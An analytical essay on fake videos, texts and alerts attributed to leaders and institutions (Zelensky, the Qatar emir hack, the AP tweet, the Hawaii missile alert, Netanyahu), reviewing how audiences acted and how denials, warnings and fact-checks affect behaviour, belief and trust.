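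The Zaluzhnyi videos and the Putin address seem to have been more convincing, but neither is known to have moved anyone to act, so a fake can evidently fail without being crude. Obvious flaws are also not enough to show that a video is fake. In 2021 Myanmar's military government accused the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption, using a video in which a detained former minister said he had given her cash and gold. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. WIRED reported a year later that technical analysis had not settled the matter, partly because the recording was poor and partly because the minister could not speak as freely as Zelensky. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on video evidence, cited the case to argue that Ukraine had been unusually well placed to rebut a fake.

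It is hardest to tell how much the warning helped. It received international coverage, so many soldiers and journalists had probably heard it, and Hetzner and Kahn think it made the troops suspicious. But the same government also issued a quick denial, and nobody compared Ukrainians who had heard the warning with those who had not. Experiments that make this comparison are better evidence on whether warnings work.

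The timing may also have mattered. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told WIRED that a more professional video could have caused a lot of confusion if it had come out earlier, during a more successful Russian advance on Kyiv. The advance had stalled by mid-March. The message would have been far less implausible in the first two days of the invasion, when rumours were spreading that Zelensky had fled and many Ukrainians did not know whether the capital would hold.

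A denial also works differently on an order than on other statements, because a leader can cancel an order whether or not he gave it. A soldier who believed the surrender video, then saw Zelensky a few minutes later telling him to keep fighting, would not have needed to work out whether the first message was fake. Even the Russian commenters who thought Zelensky had changed his mind accepted that he was not surrendering now. The new order has this effect only if people recognise it as the leader's own.

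### The emir's invented speech

The Qatar fake was a text that attributed opinions to a ruler, and a denial could not cancel those in the same way. According to Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'*, Qatari investigators found that hackers first broke into the state-run Qatar News Agency on 19 April 2017 and installed malicious software. The software seems to have been meant mainly to collect staff passwords, which would let the hackers publish stories as the agency's own journalists did. They made a last check on 20 May, as President Trump was about to arrive in Saudi Arabia for a summit with Muslim leaders.

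On 23 May the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, attended a military ceremony but gave no speech, as numerous witnesses later confirmed. At 00:13 or 00:14 on 24 May, the agency's website falsely reported that he had given one, with invented remarks about Iran, Hamas, Israel and tensions with the Trump administration. Dawn's *Qatar probes 'shameful' hacking as Gulf split exposed* (2017) reports that the hackers also used the agency's Twitter account to announce, in the foreign minister's name, that Qatar was withdrawing its ambassadors from several nearby countries.

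Qatar could not publish a denial through its news agency because the hackers controlled the agency's website and Twitter account, so officials contacted other media directly. The Government Communications Office's *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News* says that within 45 minutes the government had notified all regional broadcasters and media outlets of the hack and disowned the quotes. The 45-minute figure comes from the government itself, which had reason to present its response as prompt. But the denial did come the same day. DW's *Qatar state news agency hacked* (2017) reported it and noted that the agency's site was still down at 02:10 UTC (5:10 a.m. in Doha).

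According to Qatar, media everywhere accepted the correction except in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where outlets kept citing the quotes and Sky News Arabia and Al Arabiya quickly found studio analysts to criticise Qatar. Dawn reported that many hours after the denial, broadcasters and newspapers were still reporting the remarks in those two countries, but also elsewhere in the region.

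On 5 June, twelve days after the hack, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders, ports and airspace to it. On 23 June they presented 13 demands. Qatar says the demands drew on the fake quotes. It refused the demands, and the blockade lasted until January 2021.

Qatar's interior ministry announced in June that investigators working with the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency had confirmed the hacking. In July the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed American intelligence officials, that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE denied any role. Qatar presented further evidence, including an internet address in the UAE and a rise in Emirati visits to the agency's website in the hour before the fake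 appeared, as if people there were waiting for it. This evidence comes from one party to the dispute and from anonymous officials, but all of it suggests that the UAE was involved.

The quarrel began before the fake statements. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Doha for several months in 2014, partly over Qatar's support for the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Qatar also counted 13 hostile opinion articles in the six weeks starting in late April, about a month before the hack. It pointed to a critical conference that FDD helped to organise, held in Washington the day before the hack.

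The fake speech probably affected when the crisis began and how the four governments explained it, more than whether it happened. If the American officials were right, the Emirati leaders, at least, were not deceived, and used the speech as a pretext to persuade others, such as their own citizens, other Arab governments and perhaps Washington. Trump publicly supported the blockade on 6 June but did not mention the speech. He credited his own conversations in Saudi Arabia, in which leaders had pointed to Qatar as a source of extremist funding.

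The rebuttal was fast and true, and anyone willing to check could confirm it with people who had been at the ceremony. It failed with audiences that had a reason to ignore it. Reuters, which had a reason to be accurate, responded differently to a denial that July. It had reported that six Arab countries had written to FIFA, world football's governing body, asking it to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar, and had quoted FIFA's president as confirming this. The story came from a website built to look like a Swiss news site, and Reuters withdrew its report when FIFA denied receiving any such letter. Reuters loses customers if it keeps repeating something false. A state-aligned broadcaster in a country preparing to blockade Qatar risked nothing by repeating the fake quotes from the ceremony, and might have had trouble with its government if it stopped.

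Even to a fair-minded listener, a denial was also weaker evidence for Qatar than for Ukraine. Leaders deny nearly every fake, so the strength of a denial depends on how often they would deny something they had really said. A president who had really ordered a surrender would hardly ever deny it within minutes. If that happened in 1 case in 100, a quick denial would multiply the odds that the order was fake by about 100. A ruler who had really made embarrassing remarks about his neighbours might well disown them by morning. If half of such rulers did, the denial would only double the odds that the remarks were fake. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Qatar needed independent witnesses and investigators, while Zelensky mainly needed a phone to record his denial.

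### Officials who answered a fake

On 23 December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, posted a reply to an invented Israeli nuclear threat that he had no apparent motive for believing. An article on a website called AWD News claimed that Moshe Yaalon, who had left office as Israel's defence minister in May, had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Checking who held the job would have exposed the article, as it would have exposed the fake call from the former Ukrainian foreign minister. The Israeli defence ministry said the next day that Yaalon had never made the threat.

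Israel's denial ended the matter, because a threat, like an order, has force only while the government making it stands behind it. Once Israel disowned this one, Pakistan had nothing to respond to, even if Asif still suspected that someone had said it. The denial also suited both countries, since neither had troops near the other or any plan to fight.

During Trump's second term, a guest named Isayev on *60 Minutes*, a prime-time show on Russian state television, accused Trump of threatening Putin by reminding him how Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had died. Isayev answered with a reminder of President Kennedy's assassination. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that the threat came from a deepfake made by Ukrainian bloggers. Like Asif, Isayev gave a fake a large audience by answering it, but the only known result in both cases was a few angry words.

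In May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, a deepfake showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter aircraft. Its maker had altered video of an earlier press conference. Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public sources, reported on 9 May that the clip had drawn nearly 700,000 views on X before a correction appeared beside it, and that several Indian news outlets had carried the claim.

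The sequence of events gives little support to some press accounts that blamed online falsehoods, including this clip, for hastening the slide toward war. India had begun its strikes on 7 May, and Pakistan had already said it had shot down Indian aircraft in response. Drone attacks and shelling were under way as the clip spread. India struck Pakistani air bases early on 10 May, after further Pakistani attacks, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire the same day.

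The fake could have sped up the fighting only if someone with the authority to order an attack believed it, or felt pressure from people who did. India's air force could judge Pakistani losses from radar and its own pilots' reports, and no Indian official is known to have cited the clip as a reason for a strike. An admission of losses also doesn't obviously call for another attack, because a government that thinks it is winning can stop more easily. But Indian viewers who believed that Pakistan was losing may have wanted their government to press on, and a government that followed public opinion closely would have noticed. Nobody has measured any such pressure, and it did not prevent the ceasefire.

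### When people act on a public fake

| Fake | Channel | Apparent message | Denial | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German state radio, 1945 | The stations' own frequencies | Check phone orders, move to safe zones | Repeated warnings, which the British copied | Nobody measured it |
| Zelensky, 2022 | Hacked news channel, social media | Lay down your arms | Within minutes | Mockery, no confirmed surrenders |
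| Putin, 2023 | Hacked radio and television | Invasion, evacuation, mobilisation | Kremlin after some hours | No rush to the borders, other evacuations already under way |
| Ukrainian lawmakers, 2026 | Telegram | Surrender and talks | Unclear | About 130,000 views |
| Emir of Qatar, 2017 | Hacked state news agency | Provocative remarks on Iran, Hamas and Trump | 45 minutes, by Qatar's account | Blockade after 12 days |
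| Israeli minister, 2016 | Obscure website | Nuclear threat | The day after Asif's reply | A nuclear reminder on Twitter |
| Pakistani general, 2025 | X, then Indian news outlets | Two aircraft lost | A correction on X, after nearly 700,000 views | Wide coverage, no known effect on the fighting |

What the audience stood to gain or lose explains the outcomes of these cases better than the speed of the denial. Qatar's denial was much faster than the Kremlin's, yet only the Qatari fake preceded a major hostile act. The soldiers, the residents of Belgorod and Russian men of military age all had strong reason to check, because acting on a fake would have meant giving up their weapons, their homes or their freedom. The governments that blockaded Qatar, by contrast, gained a justification for something they already had reasons to do.

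People can use a fake as an excuse even when it has not completely fooled them. NYMAS repeats Delmer's story about the fighting around Cherbourg in 1944, when his station made up a new American phosphorus shell that could penetrate anything. A German general with orders to fight to the last man suggested, while negotiating, that the Americans fire one at his fort to prove that his position was hopeless. They fired an ordinary anti-tank shell into the wall, and he came out with his men. Delmer liked to advertise his successes, but if the story is true, the general wanted to surrender and needed something to show his superiors. A fake surrender order, whatever its quality, would be most dangerous to an army that already wanted to surrender and needed an excuse, which Ukraine's army did not in March 2022.

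The effect of a fake also depends on how long the desired action takes. Soldiers who hear a false order to surrender have to talk to their comrades, find an enemy willing to accept them and cross open ground, which gives a denial time to arrive. Investors, by contrast, can act within seconds. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, posted by an account that looked like Bloomberg's, briefly knocked about 30 points off the S&P 500 share index, according to SWP. The image did not show a leader speaking, but it is one of the few public fakes with a measurable effect on behaviour.

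Finally, the person denying the fake needs a channel that the audience can tell apart from the forger's. Zelensky had one, but Goebbels's announcers did not, because Aspidistra could reproduce everything they broadcast. If the British had announced a ceasefire in 1945, as Delmer wanted, the German government could have contradicted it on the radio, but listeners would have had to guess which broadcast to obey.

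The evidence is somewhat biased toward fakes that failed because, as with private impersonations, successes may stay secret while journalists write about exposed fakes. In most of these cases, the belief that a fake had no effect rests on an absence of reports, which is weaker evidence than a survey or a count of deserters. The bias may be smaller for public fakes than for private ones, since a mass surrender or panicked evacuation would be hard to hide and the side that caused it would want to publicize it.

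## Rebuttals: how fast they work and what they leave behind

A timely denial can stop people from acting on a fake, but they may still half believe the fake or trust the person it impersonates less. Behaviour, factual belief and trust recover at different speeds, and a rebuttal that restores one may do little for the others.

### Behaviour

Financial markets provide the most precise timings, because exchanges record every price. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Associated Press (2013) denied the report at 1:12. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes and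 soon recovered. By 1:45 it was firmly up on the day, according to WUSF's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013).

Traders probably had another reason to calm down besides the denial. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the false report never appeared on AP's news wire, the service that newsrooms subscribe to. Anyone with access to the wire could have noticed that such a major story was missing.

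On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including that of Russian state network RT. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% shortly after 10 a.m. and recovered as news of the hoax emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). With the index at roughly 4,200 that day, the fall was about 13 points, less than half the 30 that SWP gives. One Twitter user who had reported the blast expressed doubts 11 minutes later, and local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact. Outsiders had already noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted photographs or eyewitness accounts. The published times do not show whether prices began to recover before or after the official denial.

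A line of text from AP's real account moved the market about three times as far as the picture did. The comparison is loose because an injured president is worse news than an explosion near a building, but it suggests that a trusted channel can matter more than a realistic image. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger likewise found that Americans considered deepfakes of politicians about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio.

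On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at Hawaii's emergency agency sent a live official missile alert to phones, televisions and radios, apparently believing that an attack was under way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), presented to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, gives a minute-by-minute account. The alert went out at 8:07 a.m., and by 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that it was false. At 8:12 the agency stopped further transmission, but this did not remove the alerts already on people's screens or send an all-clear. The agency posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor passed it on at 8:24, and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. The correction did not go out on the alert systems until 8:45.

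The people in charge knew the alert was false for 36 of those 38 minutes. They spent the time phoning broadcasters and county officials, deciding what type of message to send as a correction, consulting the federal emergency agency and writing the text. Nobody had prepared a correction in advance, because the agency that sent the alert had never considered that it might send a false one.

Most Hawaii residents surveyed by Sarah DeYoung and colleagues checked news outlets and social media instead of seeking shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Disaster researchers call this search for confirmation "social milling". About 16% said they had seen and shared a tweet from Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, saying that the alert was a mistake. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress on behalf of the FCC that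 the alert had caused widespread panic. The survey suggests that people were frightened but mostly did not panic. Checking first gave a denial time to reach them, although in a real attack they would have lost minutes they needed to find shelter.

| Event | First denial | Reaction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | 5 minutes | Dow Jones down about 1% | 38 minutes after the tweet at the latest |
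| Pentagon image, 2023 | About 20 minutes | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Quick, exact time unclear |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | 13 minutes on the agency's social media, 38 on the alert systems | Most people surveyed sought confirmation before shelter | Anxiety still raised at least two days later |

The two market recoveries are a poor guide to how soldiers would recover from a fake. A share price returns to normal once enough traders with money know the truth, even if many other people still believe the fake, but a trench that a squad has abandoned stays empty until somebody goes back to it. Traders also watch the news all day and can reverse a sale in seconds, whereas a soldier may have no signal and may have to return under fire. Even in the market, some losses were permanent, since anyone who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyer.

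Suppose a false order to withdraw reaches 100 squads, and every ten minutes a tenth of those still in position leave. After *t* minutes, 100 × (1 − 0.9^(*t*/10)) squads have left. About 5 would have left before a rebuttal as fast as AP's, which took 5 minutes, and about 33 before one as slow as Hawaii's, which took 38. If every squad first spent 20 minutes seeking confirmation, as many Hawaiians did, none would have left before the fast rebuttal and about 17 before the slow one. The squad numbers are invented, but they illustrate that even a rebuttal everyone believes can only keep the remaining squads in place. Bringing the others back would take a new order, and they might have to fight to regain their positions.

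Unlike traders, voters usually have days or weeks to hear a denial, but they have less reason to look for one because they lose nothing personally by remaining wrong. They also vote on a fixed date that the forger knows. A market that falls on a false report can recover the next morning, but the result of an election held the morning after a fake appears normally stands.

### Factual belief

People who know that a video is fake may still use it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. To make the deepfake, the researchers filmed one actor confessing and swapped in another actor's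 face. A comparison group watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words.

The second experiment varied the warning people read before the video. A general warning told them that deepfakes exist, and a specific warning told them that this video was a deepfake. Some people read the specific warning before the real video. The table gives the share in each group who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

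| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In the comparison group, which could not hear the confession, the share was 10.4%. The deepfake raised it by about 76 percentage points without a warning and about 37 with a specific one, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. But the third experiment, with British participants and a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat, gave a similar result. The share fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56.0% with a specific one.

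Some of these people may not have believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at those who had read a warning, watched the deepfake and said afterwards that it was fake. In the three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of them still relied on the video to judge the person guilty.

This may partly reflect the artificial set-up. Carter was a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, and some participants may have judged him as they would a murderer in a film, who is still guilty within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas Ukrainian soldiers in 2022 had spent three weeks watching Zelensky refuse to leave Kyiv.

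Two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, point the same way (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*). Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake made them less sure of the politician's guilt, but they were still surer than people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also learned that the witness had fraud convictions and a habit of seeking publicity. Together, the warning and the attack on her character cut the deepfake's effect by only about half.

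Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who learn an accusation is false still want to know who was responsible, and tend to keep their original answer if nobody offers another. A rebuttal may therefore work better if it also says what actually happened. Zelensky's own video did this by showing him at work and telling Ukrainians that they were still fighting. The experiments did not test rebuttals that offer a replacement account, so this remains a reasonable guess.

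Warnings also seem to depend heavily on trust. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that a label does not help people spot a video's flaws for themselves, so it works only if they trust whoever issued it. Yet many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants seem to have looked for flaws anyway. Of those who had read the specific warning and recognised the deepfake, only 42%, 43% and 20% in the three experiments mentioned the warning as a reason, while most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. As these defects disappear, denials will have to rely more on the reputation of the person making them.

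### Trust in the person

Experiments disagree about whether a correction can restore a politician's standing. In Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), 2,085 people saw fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos, whether made with AI or simpler editing, reduced people's willingness to vote for the politician and worsened their attitudes and feelings toward the politician. Text-only fakes had neither effect. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

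Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about five days. Some of the Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some of the Dutch saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, making an extreme speech against immigration. Most viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, Petrova reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). Their opinion of the politicians still fell, especially among those who had liked them. A fact-check straight after the video made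 people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation.

The two studies' results may differ because their fact-checks addressed different questions. Petrova describes the Amsterdam team's corrections as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Showing that a claim about immigrants is false does not show that Buma never made it, whereas a fact-check in a scandal can establish that the politician did nothing wrong. The Amsterdam viewers also mostly doubted the videos from the start, so the correction could remove little false belief, and the damage must have had another cause. Perhaps the unpleasant image stayed with them. If a fake shows a president mocking dead soldiers, these results suggest that the denial should focus on the fact that he never said it and spend little time disputing the words.

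*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) also found that a fake can do harm even when people doubt it. In the experiment, 802 Austrians saw either a real video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, or one of three misleading versions with the same false message. People rated the deepfake low on credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of her.

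Some viewers distrust a deepfake without suspecting that it is fake. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 Americans to write down their thoughts after watching one of three deepfakes of Pelosi. In the plausible one, she urged the two parties to come closer together. People who distrusted it mostly thought Pelosi was insincere, whereas the implausible versions also made viewers question the footage. A foreign government might likewise reject a plausible fake peace offer as insincere and hold that against the leader. If the leader then denied making the offer, the denial would have to persuade a government that already considered the leader a liar.

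The damage in the Amsterdam study had largely faded by the last survey, about five days after the first. But participants saw the fake only once or twice, and a second viewing increased the damage among the Americans. An enemy would repeat the fake, add new ones and choose moments when the leader was already in trouble. The studies therefore support some optimism about a single fake, but less about a campaign.

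### Trust in the institution

In Hawaii the correction exposed the agency's failure. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compares 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the alert systems carried the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people mostly tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real or expressed fear. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only afterwards, when some users asked how they could believe the next alert. The researchers classified the tweets by theme and did not measure how common the mistrust was.

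Rebutting a hacked message has the same drawback. When Qatar disowned the fabricated speech attributed to its emir, it also had to admit that its state news agency had been hacked. People who believe such a denial have good reason to be more careful with that channel next time. AP could limit the damage because the hackers had taken over only its Twitter account, not its wire.

Fear also outlasted the correction of Hawaii's false missile alert. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii. According to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, anxiety in the tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear and stayed above normal for at least two days in some people. OC Weekly quotes the study as finding that the anxiety lasted at least seven days, apparently among people who had shown little anxiety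 before. Some people did not know whether to believe the first corrections, which came by tweet while the alert was still on their phones.

It is harder to tell whether people will ignore the next warning. According to the University of Georgia article, false alarms generally do not cause people to disregard later warnings. DeYoung's respondents said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a missile warning. But nobody had asked them before the false alert, and Hawaii has had real tsunamis but no missile attacks, so they may always have felt that way.

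Trust also affects how quickly the next rebuttal works. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon image could have done more harm in a country where people trusted official sources less, because the debunking might have taken longer or convinced fewer people. This is speculation about a single case, but it fits the finding that the effect of warning labels depends on trust in whoever issues them.

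### Warning before the fake appears

Prebunking means warning an audience about a fake before it appears. Its main advantage is that it can reach people before they act. In the example of the 100 squads, a rebuttal after 5 minutes came too late for some of them, while a warning the day before might have kept every squad in place.

The evidence for general warnings is weak. In the Amsterdam study, tips on questioning news sources had almost no effect. According to PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*, Barari and colleagues tested 5,750 Americans and found that short informational messages reduced the credibility of deepfakes only sometimes and only modestly. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning did more, cutting the share of people who relied on the deepfake by 24 percentage points, but it did not make people more likely to call the video fake.

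The warning also cut the share who relied on the real video, by about 8 points. This drop was smaller than the one for the fake, which might suggest that the warning helped people tell the two apart, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the same side effect in two studies, where warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real videos and deepfakes. Spearing and colleagues reviewed the earlier work and concluded that general warnings do little to improve detection and often lower trust in everything. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding them altogether.

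None of these experiments tested a warning like the one Ukraine issued on 2 March 2022. It was more specific than a reminder that deepfakes exist, because Ukraine named the person and the message to expect, but it came before there was any video to label. Such a specific warning should harm trust less than a general one, because it casts doubt on only one kind of message. Zelensky risked almost nothing by making Ukrainians suspicious of a surrender video, since he did not intend to record one. A government that warned its citizens about fake evacuation orders would take a bigger risk, because it might soon have to issue a real one.

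Little is known about how long a warning's effect lasts. Participants in the studies by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues read the warning immediately before the video, whereas Ukraine's warning had to last two weeks. The Amsterdam team followed people for several days, but its media-literacy tips hardly worked, so the study does not show how quickly a useful warning wears off. Petrova does not report whether the fact-check's effect on belief lasted until the final survey. The best evidence on both prebunking and rebuttal therefore covers the first few minutes.

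A specific correction after the fact has the better record on belief and, in Dan's experiment, on reputation as well. But it has to be accurate, because false corrections can also work. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A government that labels a genuine video as fake, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore expect to persuade some people.

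### From experiments to orders in war

None of these experiments tested what people do when they are given an order and it is then withdrawn. Most participants were volunteers answering questions on a screen, often for about a pound or a dollar, with nothing to lose by being wrong. The NATO exercise with the fake news video came closer to a military decision, but the published account does not mention a correction after the planners saw it.

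The experiments probably underestimate how well a rebuttal can cancel an order. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had to decide whether a man had taken a bribe, and the warning didn't tell them whether he had. A soldier doesn't have to answer that kind of question, because a new order is enough to cancel the false one, as with the Zelensky video. The partial influence that remains after a warning is more worrying for messages meant to change opinions, such as a video meant to convince a town that its government has given up.

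In other respects the experiments are too optimistic. Every participant who was supposed to see the correction saw it, usually on the same screen as the fake and at about the same time. In war the fake may spread through one network and the denial through another, and some units may hear only the first. The experiments also included no counterfeit corrections from an enemy, like those the British issued on German radio in 1945. Fear may also matter. The Hawaii alert is the best evidence here of how people behave when they think they are about to die, and it suggests that many will look for confirmation first. But those people were civilians with working phones, and they described their behaviour after learning that the alert was false.

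Armed forces could test some of this in a field exercise. Umpires could send a false withdrawal order to randomly chosen platoons and correct it after 2, 10 or 30 minutes, over either the same radio net or a different one. They could warn half of the platoons about false orders the week before. They could then record how many platoons moved, how many came back and how long that took. Later in the exercise, they could send a genuine withdrawal order and count how many platoons hesitated.

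## Doubt about genuine messages

A fake can do damage even if nobody believes it, because once people know that anyone can make a convincing fake of a leader, they have a reason to doubt the leader's real messages. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted several genuine videos to show that he was alive, and many social media users took each one as a further sign that he was dead.

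### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of himself issuing an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges reject it, presumably because the prosecution first has to spend time proving that the recording is real.

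The term fits only if the person denying the evidence knows that it is genuine. Many people who call a real video fake sincerely believe that AI made it, because they notice something odd or dislike what they see. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of Sudan, calls this a "perceived" deepfake. Good evidence may satisfy a person who has made an honest mistake, but a liar already knows the truth and will look for another objection. In practice, lies and honest mistakes mix, since propagandists can start a doubt that thousands of other people then hold sincerely.

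A denial is more plausible when similar denials have been true. During the 2026 war with Iran, President Trump wrote that ships and buildings shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the images (Chopra, 2026, *What's real anymore?*). Pictures of Iranian missiles hitting an American aircraft carrier were indeed false, although at least two were old images from 2013 and 2025 (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*). But Iranian missiles had also hit towns in Israel, and such a sweeping denial gives people an excuse to dismiss genuine pictures of damage.

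Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether false denials work in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. When the scandal was presented as text, the false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. When it was presented as video, the claim made little difference, apparently because people still thought a politician could not credibly deny a recording. The experiments took place before video generators were as good as they are now.

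Later evidence is less reassuring, because Clark and Lewandowsky's false warning made people rely less on a real video confession. The results are compatible, since that warning came from the researchers, whereas the politicians in the earlier experiments were defending their own careers. People may therefore still believe a video when the person it shows denies it, but trust it somewhat less when an apparently neutral source calls it fake.

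The source of a claim mattered greatly in Sudan too. Since April 2023 Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI to make an embarrassing recording of him, and added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. The recording was genuine. Mohamed sorted 105 of the most-liked comments under his post and found that 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason, given in 35.2% of the coded comments, was that AI could not have produced a conversation with insider jokes and overlapping voices. Voice systems have improved greatly since then, so that argument would be weaker today.

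Mohamed also studied reactions to an AI-generated recording that Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted in March 2024, in which Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 top comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. But only 10.3% of the coded reasons for distrust mentioned AI, while 37% concerned Gould's reputation or motives. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording but objected to what Gould said about it. Most of these commenters rejected a hostile source without detecting a fake, and might have believed the same recording from a friendlier one.

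The percentages come from a small sample, the most popular comments on two posts on one platform, and are a poor guide to Sudanese opinion. People who comment are probably more political than people who only read, and ranking comments by likes favours opinions that many readers already share. Mohamed also had to infer what commenters believed, because they were not asked.

### Netanyahu's proofs of life

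In the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many Twitter users who discussed deepfakes called real videos fake, according to a University College Cork study that its researchers summarised in The Conversation in 2023. Some lost faith in all footage from the war, and some endorsed theories that world leaders had died and that deepfakes had replaced them. The Ukrainian government may have added to the distrust by publishing its own deepfakes to teach people about the technology. Because the study looked at tweets about deepfakes, it doesn't measure how common these suspicions were among everyone else, but four years after the invasion a very similar theory about Netanyahu drew millions of views.

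Rumours that Netanyahu had died began before any suspicious video appeared. On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Revolutionary Guards' news agency, Tasnim, hinted that Iranian missiles might have killed him. His office called this fake news the same day, according to Black Dot Research's *Has Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu passed away?*. On 9 March social media users claimed that a strike had killed his brother, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). Also on 11 March, someone posted what looks like an AI-generated video of him lying on a heap of rubble.

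There were also few independent pictures of Netanyahu. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) reports that he had visited towns hit by missiles, a hospital and military bases with little or no media access, and that his own office distributed the footage. The secrecy was sensible because Iran wanted to kill him, but it left anyone who distrusted his office with little other evidence.

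On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war, by video link. In one blurry frame, the bulge of his palm below the little finger looked like a sixth finger. Social media users concluded that AI had made the video and that he must therefore be dead. One post making this argument drew nearly five million views, according to Chopra. Both inferences are weak, because current generators rarely produce extra fingers and a government might have reasons to use AI footage of a leader who was alive.

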